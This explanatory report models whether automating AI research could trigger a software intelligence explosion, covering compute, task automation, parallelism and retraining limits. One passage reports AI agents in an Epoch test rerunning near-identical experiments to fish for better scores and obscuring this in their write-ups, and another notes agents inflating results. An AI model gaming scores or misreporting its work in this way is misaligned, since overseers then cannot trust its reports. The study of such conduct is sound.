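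Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025. The 2024 spending figures imply that R&D's share was nearly three-quarters the year before. R&D compute still roughly tripled, because total capacity rose over the year from the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s to 1.7 million.

AI agents now use some of the compute available for R&D. Cunningham and colleagues quote an OpenAI statement from July 2026 that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, since it can't exceed 100%. They found no data on the current share at any company, so the current split between running AI researchers and running their experiments is unknown.

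### What spending shares show

If a company minimises its costs, an input's share of research spending shows how strongly research effort responds to a little more of that input. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at 59% to 75%, depending on what counts as research. The lower figure compares $1 billion of research compute with $700 million of salaries at OpenAI in 2024. The higher one counts only research staff, includes their equity, and uses a broader measure of R&D. Using Epoch's full $5 billion for compute with the same $700 million would give 88%, but that leaves out equity, which is a large part of researchers' pay. A company may also fail to minimise its costs because it misjudges what its inputs are worth or cannot buy as many chips as it wants. Cunningham and colleagues note that if it misjudges its inputs, the share still reflects what the company believes they are worth.

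Even an exact compute share would not determine σ. The share measures the effect of a small change at today's mix of inputs, whereas σ describes how that effect changes as the mix moves. If the compute share is two-thirds and labour increases 100-fold with experiments unchanged, research effort rises 1.5-fold when σ is 0.5, 4.6-fold when σ is 1 and 20-fold when σ is 2.58. Three companies with these values of σ would have identical budgets today. The share of R&D compute that goes to final training runs is even less informative about σ, because it leaves out labour.

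### Experiments that would settle the question

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that theory and statistics on existing data have yielded most of what they can. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each improves the software. Chance would then determine the mix of inputs, so it would no longer matter that companies influence the prices they pay. They also propose taking algorithms that work in small training runs and testing them in large ones. If most carry over, raw compute is closer to the right measure, because small experiments can replace large ones. But a test at frontier scale costs as much as a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

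Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomise staff as well as compute. Some teams would get extra researchers, some extra chips, some both and the rest neither. If extra chips raise output by a larger percentage in the teams with extra researchers than in the others, the inputs are complements (σ below 1). If the percentage is the same, σ is 1, and if it is smaller, the inputs are substitutes (σ above 1).

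Such a trial would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper options, which are to run it with AI workers instead of people or to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with double the researchers, double the compute, or double both.

The values of σ that matter would be hard to distinguish with the survey. If the inputs are equally important today and progress is proportional to research effort, doubling only the number of researchers speeds up progress by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if σ is 1 and by 47% if σ is 2.58. Few managers could judge a hypothetical to within a few percentage points. A hundredfold increase in labour would separate the three cases easily. A company can make that increase with AI agents but not with people, so the version with AI workers may be more informative as well as cheaper. The result would apply to the agents available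 at the time, which may duplicate one another's ideas more than people do.

No company appears to have published a trial that varies both inputs at random, and observational results are a poor substitute. For example, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of AI coding agents, found that with agent and model held fixed, runs that used more of their compute budget scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs. The paper warns that this does not show what a larger budget would achieve, since an agent may continue for longer when its search is going well.

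*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closest to the proposed experiment. It holds the compute budget fixed and varies the researcher, testing 20 models and 24 human experts on eight AI research problems. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent carried out the experiments for everyone on a single H100 chip. The budget was 40 hours of chip time, and models could think for any length of time within an overall limit of 120 hours. To reach the same score, the best human expert needed 2.3 times as much chip time as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

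At this scale, better thinking replaced more than half of the experimental compute, which is hard to reconcile with a σ of 0. This does not show how far the replacement could go, because Jaffe and Sherburn varied the quality of the researcher rather than the amount of labour, and one comparison at one budget fits many values of σ. They also found that frontier models' saving in chip time to reach a given result has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Final scores with the whole budget, measured relative to the experts, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

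In an illustrative calculation, Jaffe and Sherburn put the first trend into the AI Futures Model, which raised the probability of an acceleration driven by research taste alone from 51% to 88%. This assumes that the trend continues and applies to frontier research, but they chose tasks that gave quick feedback and fit on one chip. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on whether better judgement also reduces the need for near-frontier experiments. Testing that would require the same comparison at a much larger scale.

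## Research tasks that still need people

Jaffe and Sherburn isolated judgement by having the same coding agent run everyone's experiments. Real research combines judgement with many other tasks, and AI does some of them far better than others. The formulas so far leave this out because they assume AI labour can replace human labour in every task. If some essential tasks still need people, cognitive labour (N) has its own limit, however many chips a company owns.

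### Amdahl's law

The simplest version of this limit comes from computer engineering. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a computation helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If a fraction p of the work runs s times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 90 for writing code and 10 for deciding what to test. If AI writes the code ten times faster, the project takes 19 hours, a 5.3-fold speedup. Even if the code takes no time, the 10 hours of deciding remain, so better coding can't speed up the project more than tenfold. If coding were half the work, the limit would be twofold.

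Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of work, but a research team can change the mix. When writing code takes almost no effort, the team can write and test five versions of an idea instead of spending a day deciding which version is best. Coding then partly replaces deliberation, and the gain can exceed Amdahl's limit. How far it exceeds the limit depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which in this section describes how easily one research task replaces another.

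### From single programs to whole fields of research

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, 2017) builds this flexibility into a model of the economy. It treats production as a large set of tasks, some of which machines can do, and combines the tasks with a CES function. When σ is below 1, better machines make their own tasks cheap, and the tasks that still need people take up a growing share of total cost. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that concerts grow more expensive relative to factory goods because a string quartet takes as long to play as it always has. Each improvement in the machines then adds less than the one before, unless the machines also take over new tasks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, this is why the 2017 paper emphasises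 full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the approach to a laboratory with a fixed budget. The effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are, which σ measures. In the main example, σ is 0.5, machines do half of the tasks, and the laboratory spends a third of its budget on them.

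This laboratory's rate of progress would rise only 2.25-fold if machines became infinitely productive but took over no new tasks, or if they took over every human task but became no more productive. But infinitely productive machines that also took over a quarter of the human tasks would speed up progress 4-fold, and 225-fold if they took over 90%. However productive machines become, a tenfold speed-up requires them to take over at least about half of the human tasks. If they take over 80%, they need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now to achieve that speed-up.

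These figures apply when AI can improve all of a laboratory's equipment. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and microscopes and other instruments do the rest, infinitely productive AI raises the rate of progress by 44% instead of 125%. Benjamin Jones therefore expects enormous gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics, and possibly modest ones in fields that depend on experiments, such as drug development. AI research falls between them, since its experiments run on computers but still need chips.

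The evidence that σ is as low as 0.5 comes mainly from earlier work by Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about that value. But they observed how output varied with the people involved, and machines may combine with people differently. Benjamin Jones also points out that a computer can finish in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if σ were 1, a millionfold improvement in tasks that made up 1% of the work would raise output by only 15%. The example points to a low σ only if calculation was once a large part of economics.

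### Too few abilities or too few AI workers

A laboratory can buy more AI at the market price, but an AI company in a software intelligence explosion has a fixed stock of chips. It can therefore have too few AI workers, as well as lack AI with the right abilities. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates these two shortages. Its task model has a fixed number of human researchers (L), a share of tasks that AI can do (α), and a quantity of AI labour in researcher-equivalents (here called X).

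If AI labour is unlimited, cognitive labour cannot exceed

L · (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

This ceiling combines two gains. First, people move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. If AI can do half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human attention. When σ is 0, this is the only gain, and the ceiling equals Amdahl's limit of 1/(1−α). Second, when σ is above 0, the abundant work on automated tasks partly makes up for the scarce work on human ones. With half of the tasks automated and σ at 0.61, this multiplies the first gain by 3.0, so the ceiling is 5.9 times what people would achieve alone.

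When AI labour is limited, the model gives

N = [α^(1/σ)·X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

as long as α is below X/(L+X). Above that point N is simply L + X, the total workforce. The table shows cognitive labour as a multiple of the human-only level, with σ at 0.61.

| Automated share (α) | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
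| 10% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

When AI can do only 10% of the tasks, additional AI workers achieve nothing, and a company gains only if its models learn to do more of the work. At 50%, increasing AI labour from ten times human labour to an unlimited amount adds less than 40% to output. At 90%, a company with ten AI researcher-equivalents for each person already gets 11 times the human-only output. That is the most its combined workforce can supply, so new abilities would barely help. It needs more AI workers, which means more inference compute or more efficient models. With this workforce, the main constraint shifts from AI's abilities to the number of AI workers when AI can do ten elevenths of the tasks, or 91%. At that point, AI's tasks and people's tasks each get the same amount of labour,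 and assigning AI another task would only take labour away from the rest.

The value of 0.61 for σ comes from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy, and the paper gives a possible range of 0 to 0.83. Across that range, the ceiling with 90% of tasks automated runs from 10 to more than 700,000. With AI labour at ten times human labour, however, the result stays between 10 and 11, so uncertainty about σ matters very little unless AI labour is abundant.

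The estimate in the first section suggests that a developer's chips could sustain millions of expert-level AI researchers alongside a few thousand human ones, a ratio of around a thousand to one. At that ratio, the tasks AI couldn't do would hold research back until AI could do about 99% of the work. But the task model leaves out experiments, and a company that used its chips this way would have few left to run them. That shortage would compound the effect of the missing abilities. With a at 0.5 and ρ at −0.2, the earlier formula for research effort converts the table's 11-fold rise in cognitive labour into a 2.9-fold rise in research effort, and its 366-fold rise into an 8.4-fold one.

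### Measuring the automated share

There is no public list of all the tasks AI researchers do, so the paper infers the growth of α from time horizons. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half of the time. This length, the model's time horizon, has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The paper assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. It fits a curve to the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test suite and calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people, with a plausible range of 30% to 73%. At the central rate, AI would go from doing half of the work to nine-tenths in about eight months, provided that training compute also kept growing.

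That calculation assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. But AI may manage a routine rewrite of a codebase, which takes weeks, before it can choose between two research directions, which may take an experienced scientist ten minutes. The 96 tasks are also limited to those METR could time and score, so they may not represent the work of a laboratory.

Direct inventories avoid both problems. Anthropic has sorted its own model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI has automated it. The company published only aggregate shares, without the list or the individual ratings, so outsiders cannot use the inventory to calculate α. Epoch AI has published a taxonomy of more than sixty tasks in six categories, with its own judgement, on a scale from 0 to 5, of how much current AI automates each task.

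An inventory weighted by current staff time will understate the automated share, because people stop spending time on tasks as AI takes them over. Weights from before automation would correspond better to α in the model.

### What AI agents achieved on their own in 2026

In tests of whole projects in 2026, agents did best when the goal was a single number they could measure quickly.

METR (2026) tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. From interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind past entries, METR put the human cost at very roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement, or about 16 hours of work.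 It then gave agents a record set in March 2026 and let each spend thousands of dollars trying to improve it.

The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested them. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, according to *METR introduces a new metric*, an article by the news site The Decoder. People had put an estimated $250,000 of effort into the contest. The contest's maintainer considered about 70% of the better models' changes usable, but described most as adjustments to existing settings.

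METR explains why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, even if the agent beats a person with a budget of $1,000. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement soon runs out of them, and further runs repeat the same search. More spending then adds little until a better model can find other kinds, just as extra AI labour adds little in the task model when α is low.

Newer models have moved that limit. In *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the AI company Prime Intellect ran 18 models on a related contest to improve the optimiser, the part of the training program that adjusts the model. Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to the benchmark's target, compared with 39.4% for Opus 4.8. METR's figures are therefore a poor guide to what agents could do on such problems by the end of the year.

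Finding a new method proved harder than improving a known program. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a technique for post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Epoch compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper or had internet access. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, apparently by reusing older methods. It also slowed training, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after accounting for this.

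Both agents also reran nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance, and obscured this in their write-ups. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Epoch then tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the human paper. These models did not need to come up with the idea, but they still fell short of the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as does coming up with them.

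In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research that has no score to maximise. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running on Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the papers to review the results as they would a conference submission. The questions were about the personas that language models adopt and about detecting changes in the kind of data fed to a model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further credits for experiments.

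The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

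The failures came from the agents' decisions about the research. Their initial hypotheses resembled the human authors' own, but the agents abandoned them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers had also already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and most of the other material so that others can judge the papers' quality.

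Later models still fall short of people in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

These tests show that the automated share of tasks is below 100%, but they provide little evidence on whether it is 50% or 95%. An agent that lacks one essential skill can fail a whole project even if it does everything else well, but it might be very useful if a person supplied that skill. In the task model, a company with 95% of tasks automated and ten times as much AI labour as human labour gets 11 times the human-only output, although none of its agents could finish a project alone. METR did not test people and agents together. It expects that people who choose well when to use an agent would outperform people or agents working alone, but notes that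 in some earlier research people with AI help did worse than people without it.

### Whether judgement is the last obstacle

Researchers have long expected engineering to be automated first. Those interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) considered it easier to automate than coming up with ideas. The results from Kirgis and colleagues fit that forecast but refine it. The agents had reasonable ideas but lacked a sense of what evidence would settle a question and when to start again.

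Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI can already automate coding, a major component of AI research, and so speeds up everyone who does it. In a later discussion in Import AI, Clark concedes that there is little evidence of AI contributing insights that change a field. He also cites O-ring automation, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The idea is that where one faulty part can ruin the whole, people freed from routine work by AI can concentrate on improving the parts they still do, so their judgement becomes more valuable as automation advances.

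Several results suggest that AI is taking over some of this judgement too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes outperforming human experts. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the best model reached the best expert's score with less than half the chip time. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claims that Claude can handle the incremental work between major shifts in approach and that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. That percentage counts a choice between two settings the same as a choice between two research programmes, so the few decisions people still make could be the most important ones.

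The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. AI did well when someone had already framed the choice and an experiment would soon show who was right. It did badly when it had to frame the problem itself and had no score to show that the project was failing. Companies can train models on the first kind of judgement because it produces quick feedback, but to train them on the second kind, they need a reliable way to recognise good research.

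AI reviewers might come to judge papers in place of people. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human reviewers raised, but buried the worst ones among minor complaints. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance, but both papers deserved rejection, so this does not show that the tool could recognise a good one. A separate AI reviewer did recommend accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

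The task model may also understate how much good judgement matters. It responds to an objection to older models, which imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Dividing research into tasks means that extra coding cannot fully replace good decisions. Within each task, however, better work is still equivalent to more work. If many adequate choices of research direction cannot replace one excellent choice, people may remain the bottleneck even when AI can perform the task.

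Besides choosing ideas, people have to check results, because agents sometimes inflate them. The need for checking grows with the amount of AI work, whereas the task model gives people a fixed share of tasks. If each hour of AI labour required three minutes of a person's attention, staff who did nothing else could check twenty hours of AI labour for every hour they worked, and any more would go unchecked. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their two projects, but a company cannot skip the checking until it knows which results it can trust.

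How much AI's lack of judgement limits progress also depends on how much of the research driving that progress is open-ended, which Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. If half of the effort goes into open-ended decisions that AI cannot make, cognitive labour can reach at most about six times the human-only level, even with unlimited agents. If frontier companies advance mainly by improving measurable scores, and such decisions take up 1% of the effort, AI workers and experiments will run short long before human judgement does.

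## Waiting time and the limits of working in parallel

Even if a company had enough chips and AI could do every research task, its research would not speed up in proportion to the number of AI researchers. Some would duplicate others' work, for example by discovering the same algorithm. They would also have to wait for each experiment to finish before they could analyse the result and choose the next experiment.

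### The cost of duplicated work

The loss from duplication depends on λ, the exponent on research effort in the law of motion. At λ = 0.5, 100 times the effort gives 10 times the rate of progress. The table shows the immediate change in the rate, before ideas get harder to find, assuming experiments grow along with labour.

| λ | 10 times the effort | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
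| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 16 | 63 | 4,000 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 32 | 178 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Researchers have little evidence for the values of λ they use. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate progress after full automation with λ at 0.6, and say they know of no good evidence for the figure. Because experimental compute stays fixed in their simulation, they multiply λ by 0.5, their estimate of labour's share in software progress. This gives an exponent, which they call p, of 0.3, so doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by 23%. Across their range for p, from 0.15 to 0.6, the speed-up is between 11% and 52%.

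*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for technology across the whole economy. With these values, technology improves by 1.25% a year if research effort grows by 4% a year, roughly its historical rate. Halving both values gives the same 1.25%, so long-run growth fits both pairs equally well. For the same reason, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates only ratios that contain λ and never gives λ itself a value. But the choice between the pairs matters a great deal if effort jumps suddenly. A thousandfold increase raises the rate of progress 178-fold if λ is 0.75, and only 13-fold if it is 0.375.

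In Davidson and Houlden's model, this uncertainty affects how quickly progress accelerates more than whether it does. Progress accelerates if r, the returns to research after allowing for fixed compute, exceeds 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. If r stays at 1.5, the pace of progress doubles after 10 doublings of efficiency when p is 0.3, after 20 when p is 0.15, and after 5 when p is 0.6.

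A constant λ may also be too optimistic for a very large workforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a fast-growing population of AI researchers could begin with the tasks that are easiest to divide. λ would then fall as later researchers took on tasks that are harder to divide. How easily work divides also depends on the state of the field. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which asks when a crash programme could produce human-level AI, points out that many teams can work at once in a field with several promising approaches. Extra money helps less when each problem depends on the solution to the previous one, or when tests take a long time.

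### A ceiling on useful parallel work

Computer scientists have an exact measure of how far waiting limits a calculation, called parallelism. *Parallelism*, a glossary entry from the parallel programming project OpenCilk, defines it as the ratio of work, the total computing time, to span, the time taken by the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. This ratio is the largest speed-up possible with infinitely many processors. If a project needs 1,000 hours of work and its longest chain takes 50 hours, no number of workers can finish it more than 20 times faster than one worker could.

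The law of motion has no such ceiling. However many researchers a company already has, doubling their number speeds up progress by the same percentage. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Yet at λ = 0.5, the standard equation implies that about 2.8 billion times the research effort would produce a year's worth of progress every ten minutes.

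Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds another input, parallelization technology, which is anything that lets researchers divide their work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would be one example, because engineers could test many changes at once. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is another. In Trammell's model, useful research effort is the smaller of two amounts: the raw effort and the effort that current parallelization technology can absorb. This limit can rise over time, but adding researchers does not raise it immediately.

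The outcome after full automation depends on how fast this technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than the technological frontier, an explosion occurs but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

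Suppose the ceiling binds and each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises it by q%. By the law of motion, progress then keeps accelerating only if q·r exceeds 1, so if r is 1.5, q must exceed two-thirds. This condition has the same form as the earlier one for experiments, but a company could meet one and fail the other.

An r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion in Trammell's model but no longer sufficient. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than any difficulty in using them at once. Past growth therefore provides little evidence about q, because research has rarely reached the ceiling on parallel work. The model does not show where that ceiling is now, and it could bind at a thousand AI researchers or at a billion. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion.

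A company with enough chips could avoid waiting by running every possible experiment at once, but only if the chain of experiments is short. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row, each with two possible results, and each result calls for a different next experiment. To run them all at once, the company must prepare for every sequence of results, which takes 1,023 experiments instead of 10. With twenty in a row, it takes more than a million. Trammell gives the extreme case of a model with 10 trillion parameters. Even if each parameter were a single bit, the model would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many to store, let alone test.

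Each experiment also contains a chain of calculations that must run in order. More chips let researchers run more experiments at the same time, but finishing a single chain sooner requires better technology, such as faster chips. If the stock of chips is fixed, a software intelligence explosion would have to reduce that time through algorithms that need fewer successive steps.

The other source of the ceiling, coordination, may be easier to overcome. AIs doing research can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. But identical knowledge also leads to similar ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Copies of today's models vary less than the members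 of human teams do, although companies may eventually be able to train more varied AI teams.

Better research judgement would weaken the practical importance of Trammell's result, which concerns only the gain from a larger research population.

To measure the ceiling, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as making the NanoGPT training program more efficient, for a fixed period. The results would show at what group size additional agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination software raises that number. The experiment would have to separate the effect of duplicated work from the depletion of ideas, since a larger group also uses up the easy improvements sooner.

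### More workers and faster workers

Thirty AI researchers working at human speed and one working at thirty times human speed do the same amount of thinking in a day. But the fast one can build each thought on the last, and it has no colleagues whose work it might duplicate. Faster thinking therefore speeds up a chain of dependent steps in a way that a larger team cannot.

Davidson and Houlden estimate how much this matters. They define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. In their formula, duplicated work and scarce experiments both reduce the benefit of adding workers, but only scarce experiments reduce the benefit of faster thinking. Thirty times as many workers make progress 2.8 times as fast (30^0.3), and thirty times the thinking speed makes it 5.5 times as fast (30^0.5), for a combined 15-fold speed-up.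 The same 900-fold increase in thinking would make progress 7.7 times as fast if it came entirely from more workers at human speed, and 30 times as fast if it came entirely from speed.

Even the lower estimate for extra workers may be too high if they reach Trammell's ceiling. The estimate for speed leaves out the time experiments take. Suppose a project has ten rounds, each with two days of thinking followed by a three-day experiment. A human researcher needs 50 days. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast needs about 31, and one who thinks infinitely fast still needs 30, because the experiments alone take 30 days. Given enough chips, thirty human-speed researchers could complete thirty such projects in 50 days, but they could not finish any one of them sooner.

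A fast researcher can use the waiting time to plan other experiments or start other projects. This raises total output, but it is also parallel work, with the same limits. Faster thinking helps most when the thinking takes much longer than the tests. In the ten-round project, it soon stops helping unless researchers also redesign the experiments to finish sooner.

Better software may also increase the number of AI workers more than their speed. Davidson and Houlden cite a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective training compute would allow 1,000 times as many AI researchers, who would be significantly more capable but think only four times as fast. By Davidson and Houlden's formula, the extra researchers would speed up progress about eightfold and the faster thinking twofold. The greater capability would add to this, and may matter more than either.

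### Training time and the number of generations

A company that improves its AI by training a new model from scratch has to wait for the training run as well as for the research. If each model must finish training before it can help design the next, three-month runs allow at most four generations a year, and one-month runs allow at most twelve. Starting a new three-month run every six weeks would produce models more often, but a discovery would still take three months to reach a finished model, and the overlapping runs would have to share chips.

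Research can continue during a run, but the AI researchers do not improve in the meantime. Suppose β is 1 and the AI workforce can double efficiency in the first month. If the workforce stays the same, efficiency reaches four times its starting level after three months, rather than the eight times that monthly doubling would give, because ideas get harder to find.

Eth and Davidson expect developers to respond by shortening their training runs, and estimate that the acceleration would then take about 20% longer. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains why. In its central case, efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. Developers can achieve this by using one further doubling of efficiency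 to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. Doubling the pace of the whole cycle therefore takes about six doublings of efficiency instead of five.

The 20% figure therefore applies to doublings of efficiency, not directly to months. It also depends on how strong the feedback is. If the pace of research would otherwise double with every doubling of efficiency, with retraining it would take two doublings instead of one. Retraining thus slows the most explosive scenarios far more than the moderate ones.

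The delay is much longer if full automation arrives before companies have shortened their runs. Forethought simulated this case in a simple spreadsheet, with software already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table gives the number of months until efficiency becomes infinite in the model, a proxy for the end of the explosion.

| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
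|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

With a 100-day first run, the explosion takes roughly three times as long as it would without retraining, and with a 30-day first run about twice as long. Waiting accounts for only part of the extra time, because the version with retraining also splits its compute equally between research and training, while the other version uses all of it for research. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless runs are already shorter when it begins, or companies find large gains that need no retraining.

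When Davidson and Houlden added gradually shortening training runs to their own simulation, the results barely changed. The chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without. Retraining does not lower this chance because the simulation also lets training runs lengthen again when progress slows, which makes the slowdown gentler.

Both calculations assume that developers can keep halving the length of a run. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually, and shows that this would stop progress from becoming infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. Suppose the first generation takes eight months and each later one takes half as long as the last. Infinitely many generations would then fit into 16 months. If no generation can take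 less than a month, only four fit into the first 15 months, and after that the company gets twelve a year.

A minimum generation time limits how many generations fit into a given period, but not how much each one improves on the last. Progress could therefore still accelerate if each generation brought a larger proportional gain than the one before. But the research behind each gain would have to fit into the same short period. That would take many more researchers working at once, so duplicated work and tasks that must wait for earlier results would hold back progress more.

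Some improvements do not require training a new model. A company can give a finished model better prompts and tools, make it cheaper to run, or fine-tune it, and use the improved version for research almost immediately. Davidson and Houlden think these gains could be large, but warn that they may diminish steeply while the underlying model stays the same.

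## Whether progress stays slow at first and then accelerates

Scarce experiments, unautomated tasks and waiting time all weaken the feedback loop from better AI to faster research, but the strength of each effect may change as AI improves. People may be the main constraint while AI can do only part of the work, whereas chips or training time may limit progress more once AI can do nearly all of it. Progress could therefore speed up very little for some time and then accelerate, or the speedup could come early and then fade.

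### The threshold

Suppose algorithmic efficiency (A) rises by 1%. If the rate of discovery, dA/dt, also rises by 1%, A keeps growing at the same percentage rate, so growth is exponential. If the rate of discovery rises by more than 1%, the percentage growth rate increases with A, and progress accelerates by itself. If it rises by less, growth slows unless the number of people or chips supplied from outside the loop keeps increasing.

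Cunningham and colleagues add up this response over every path by which A affects discovery. The law of motion contains two such paths. Along the direct one, ideas get harder to find, so a 1% rise in A changes the rate of discovery by (1−β)%. Along the other, better AI adds to research effort (R). If a 1% rise in A raises R by ε%, the rate of discovery rises by a further λ·ε%. Progress accelerates by itself if

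(1 − β) + λ·ε > 1

Because the returns to research (r) equal λ/β, this condition is the same as r·ε > 1, where r·ε is the strength of the loop. If r is 1.2, ε must exceed 0.83.

A loop with a strength below 1 still speeds up progress. If outside inputs add to research effort at a steady rate, the law of motion implies that efficiency eventually grows 1/(1 − r·ε) times as fast as it would without feedback. A strength of 0.2 makes growth 25% faster, 0.5 doubles it, and 0.9 makes it ten times as fast. A loop that strengthens steadily therefore speeds up progress only a little at first, and much more as its strength nears 1.

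### How strong the loop was in 2026

Nobody can observe ε directly, so Cunningham and colleagues split it into the gain in AI capability from better algorithms and the gain in research effort from more capable AI. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Three numbers determine the strength of this feedback loop.

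- They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
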